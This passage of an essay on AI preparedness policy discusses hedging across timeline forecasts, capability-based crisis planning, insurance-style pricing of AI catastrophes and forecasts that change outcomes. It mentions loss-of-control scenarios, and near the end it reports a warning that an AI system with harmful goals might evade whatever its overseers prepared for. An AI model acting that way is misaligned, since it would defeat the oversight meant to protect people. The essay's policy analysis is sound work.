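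The result depends on whose forecast one uses. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord divides it, gives a 63% chance that AI will match top human experts by January 2033, so a project that produces results only after that date would keep 37% of its value. If a quicker project is worth half as much as the slow one, the slow project is better under Ord's forecast and the quick one is better under Kokotajlo's. Others argue that the quick work is safer under either forecast, because work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

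A portfolio prepares for each scenario separately, even though it can resemble an average. Suppose a foundation has ten grants to make and thinks early and late arrival are equally likely. The first grant aimed at a period is worth 10 points if AI arrives in that period and nothing otherwise, and each further grant is worth 80% as much as the one before. Ten grants for the same period would be worth about 45 points if AI arrived then and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of about 22. Five grants for each period would be worth about 34 points in either case. This split includes no grants for a date halfway between the two periods, whereas averaging the dates would suggest planning for that date.

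Critics object that hedging spreads resources too thinly, and sometimes they are right. In the same example, if a testing laboratory needs at least six grants to open, five for each period would achieve nothing in either case. The foundation would do better to back one period fully and leave the other to somebody else. Ord therefore thinks the balance matters most across the whole field, since individuals can specialise as long as they don't all choose the same date. But nobody manages the field's whole portfolio, and Ord says it is hard even to know what is in it.

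Preparing for late arrival also means preparing for a different world. Ord writes that by 2035 the leading AI companies may have changed, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have made AI a central political issue. He therefore advises people planning for that period to rely less on today's companies and politicians, and to be more open to policies that look impossible now.

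### Abilities that many crises would need

Some preparations are useful whenever AI arrives and whatever goes wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from defence to find them. Planners list what a government must be able to do and check how many different crises would require each capability, instead of ranking threats by likelihood.

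The paper gives a British example of what can go wrong otherwise. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so planners had roughly the right kind of disaster in mind. But their preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues first collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, they look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. Next they rate each government ability against each scenario. They ask whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have. Finally, they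 apply different decision rules to the ratings, such as favouring abilities that help without doing harm, or those that matter most in the worst cases.

Bringing government bodies together quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or nearly first under most rules. If that result holds, governments could start on both without agreeing about probabilities or how much risk to accept. The main exception was a rule that counted only decisive actions, which left out small benefits even if they occurred in almost every crisis. Bringing government bodies together quickly was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use was decisive in 32%, the highest share.

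The paper rightly presents these findings as tentative. Its researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Perhaps more striking, only one of the 13 could usually be improvised. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with half of them might be barely better off than one with none. As with the flood wall, this is a reason to doubt that half-preparation is a safe compromise.

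Mengesha and colleagues leave out probabilities, but they acknowledge that if every scenario counts equally, whoever chooses the scenarios decides the weights. Of the 15 disaster scenarios on an earlier American list, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting preparations were skewed toward terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues' own scenarios fit a world of fast AI progress better than a slow one. Their method also doesn't set triggers for when to act.

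### Putting a price on imagined disasters

A government with a list of useful abilities still has to decide how much to spend on them, and that depends on how likely the scenarios are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost.

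They model the idea on an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one case, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning and spreads radioactive caesium on a light wind. In the AI version, an agency would write a story, send it to the underwriters, combine their estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start again with a new story. If a type of disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, then

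expected annual loss = λ × ξ

and the total is the sum over all types. Suppose one imagined attack has a 1-in-200 chance each year and would cost $100 billion, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would cost $2 trillion. The expected losses are $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year. An analyst who counted only past events would put both at zero.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the two groups because a good story seems more likely than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters showed. Underwriters have no stake in the story and can say they don't believe it. If they lower the estimated chance of the second attack to 1 in 100,000, its expected loss falls from $2 billion to $20 million a year. The exercise can therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

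The terrorism programme is a weaker precedent than it seems, though, because it mainly asks insurers to estimate losses, not probabilities. Losses are easier to estimate because an insurer knows which buildings it covers in Atlanta. The probability of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, so insurers would need the probability of any attack of that general kind, and someone has to decide how broad the kind is. If two scenarios describe overlapping kinds of attack, adding their expected losses counts some disasters twice.

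Carpenter and colleagues list further limits. Underwriters can't check their estimates against disasters that never happen, so they may not improve with practice. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although a failed power grid would also bring down banks and transport. The model also assumes a finite average loss, which is wrong if the tail is fat enough. The proposal is still a mathematical argument, and nobody has shown that it produces better estimates of AI risk in practice.

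### When plans change the odds

These calculations treat the chance of transformation as fixed, but a government's plan can change it. If full preparation includes subsidies for chips and power stations, it might raise the chance from 46% to 60%. Its expected value would then be 14, well above the staged plan's 10.1. Part of that advantage would come from making transformation more likely, and if transformation also carried a risk of catastrophe that the scores left out, the higher number would be misleading.

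Forecasts can have the same effect. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Chip companies began using it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predictions that powerful AI is close may attract money and talent that bring it closer, or provoke regulation that delays it.

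Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. Carpenter and colleagues warn that criminals could learn from published catastrophe scenarios, and that an AI system with harmful goals might avoid whatever its overseers had prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although other governments and companies would then be unable to learn from them.

An ordinary forecast doesn't show a minister how much her own actions would change the outcome. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, and she can spend $1 billion on prevention. The spending is worthwhile if it cuts the chance to 18%, which saves $2 billion on average, but not if it cuts the chance only to 19.5%, which saves $0.5 billion. She can't work out which case applies from the 20% forecast alone. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions,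 such as how likely the disaster is with the programme and without it.

The government either runs the programme or doesn't, so only one of the two answers can be checked. If it runs the programme and no disaster follows, critics may call the warning a false alarm, and the minister will struggle to prove them wrong.
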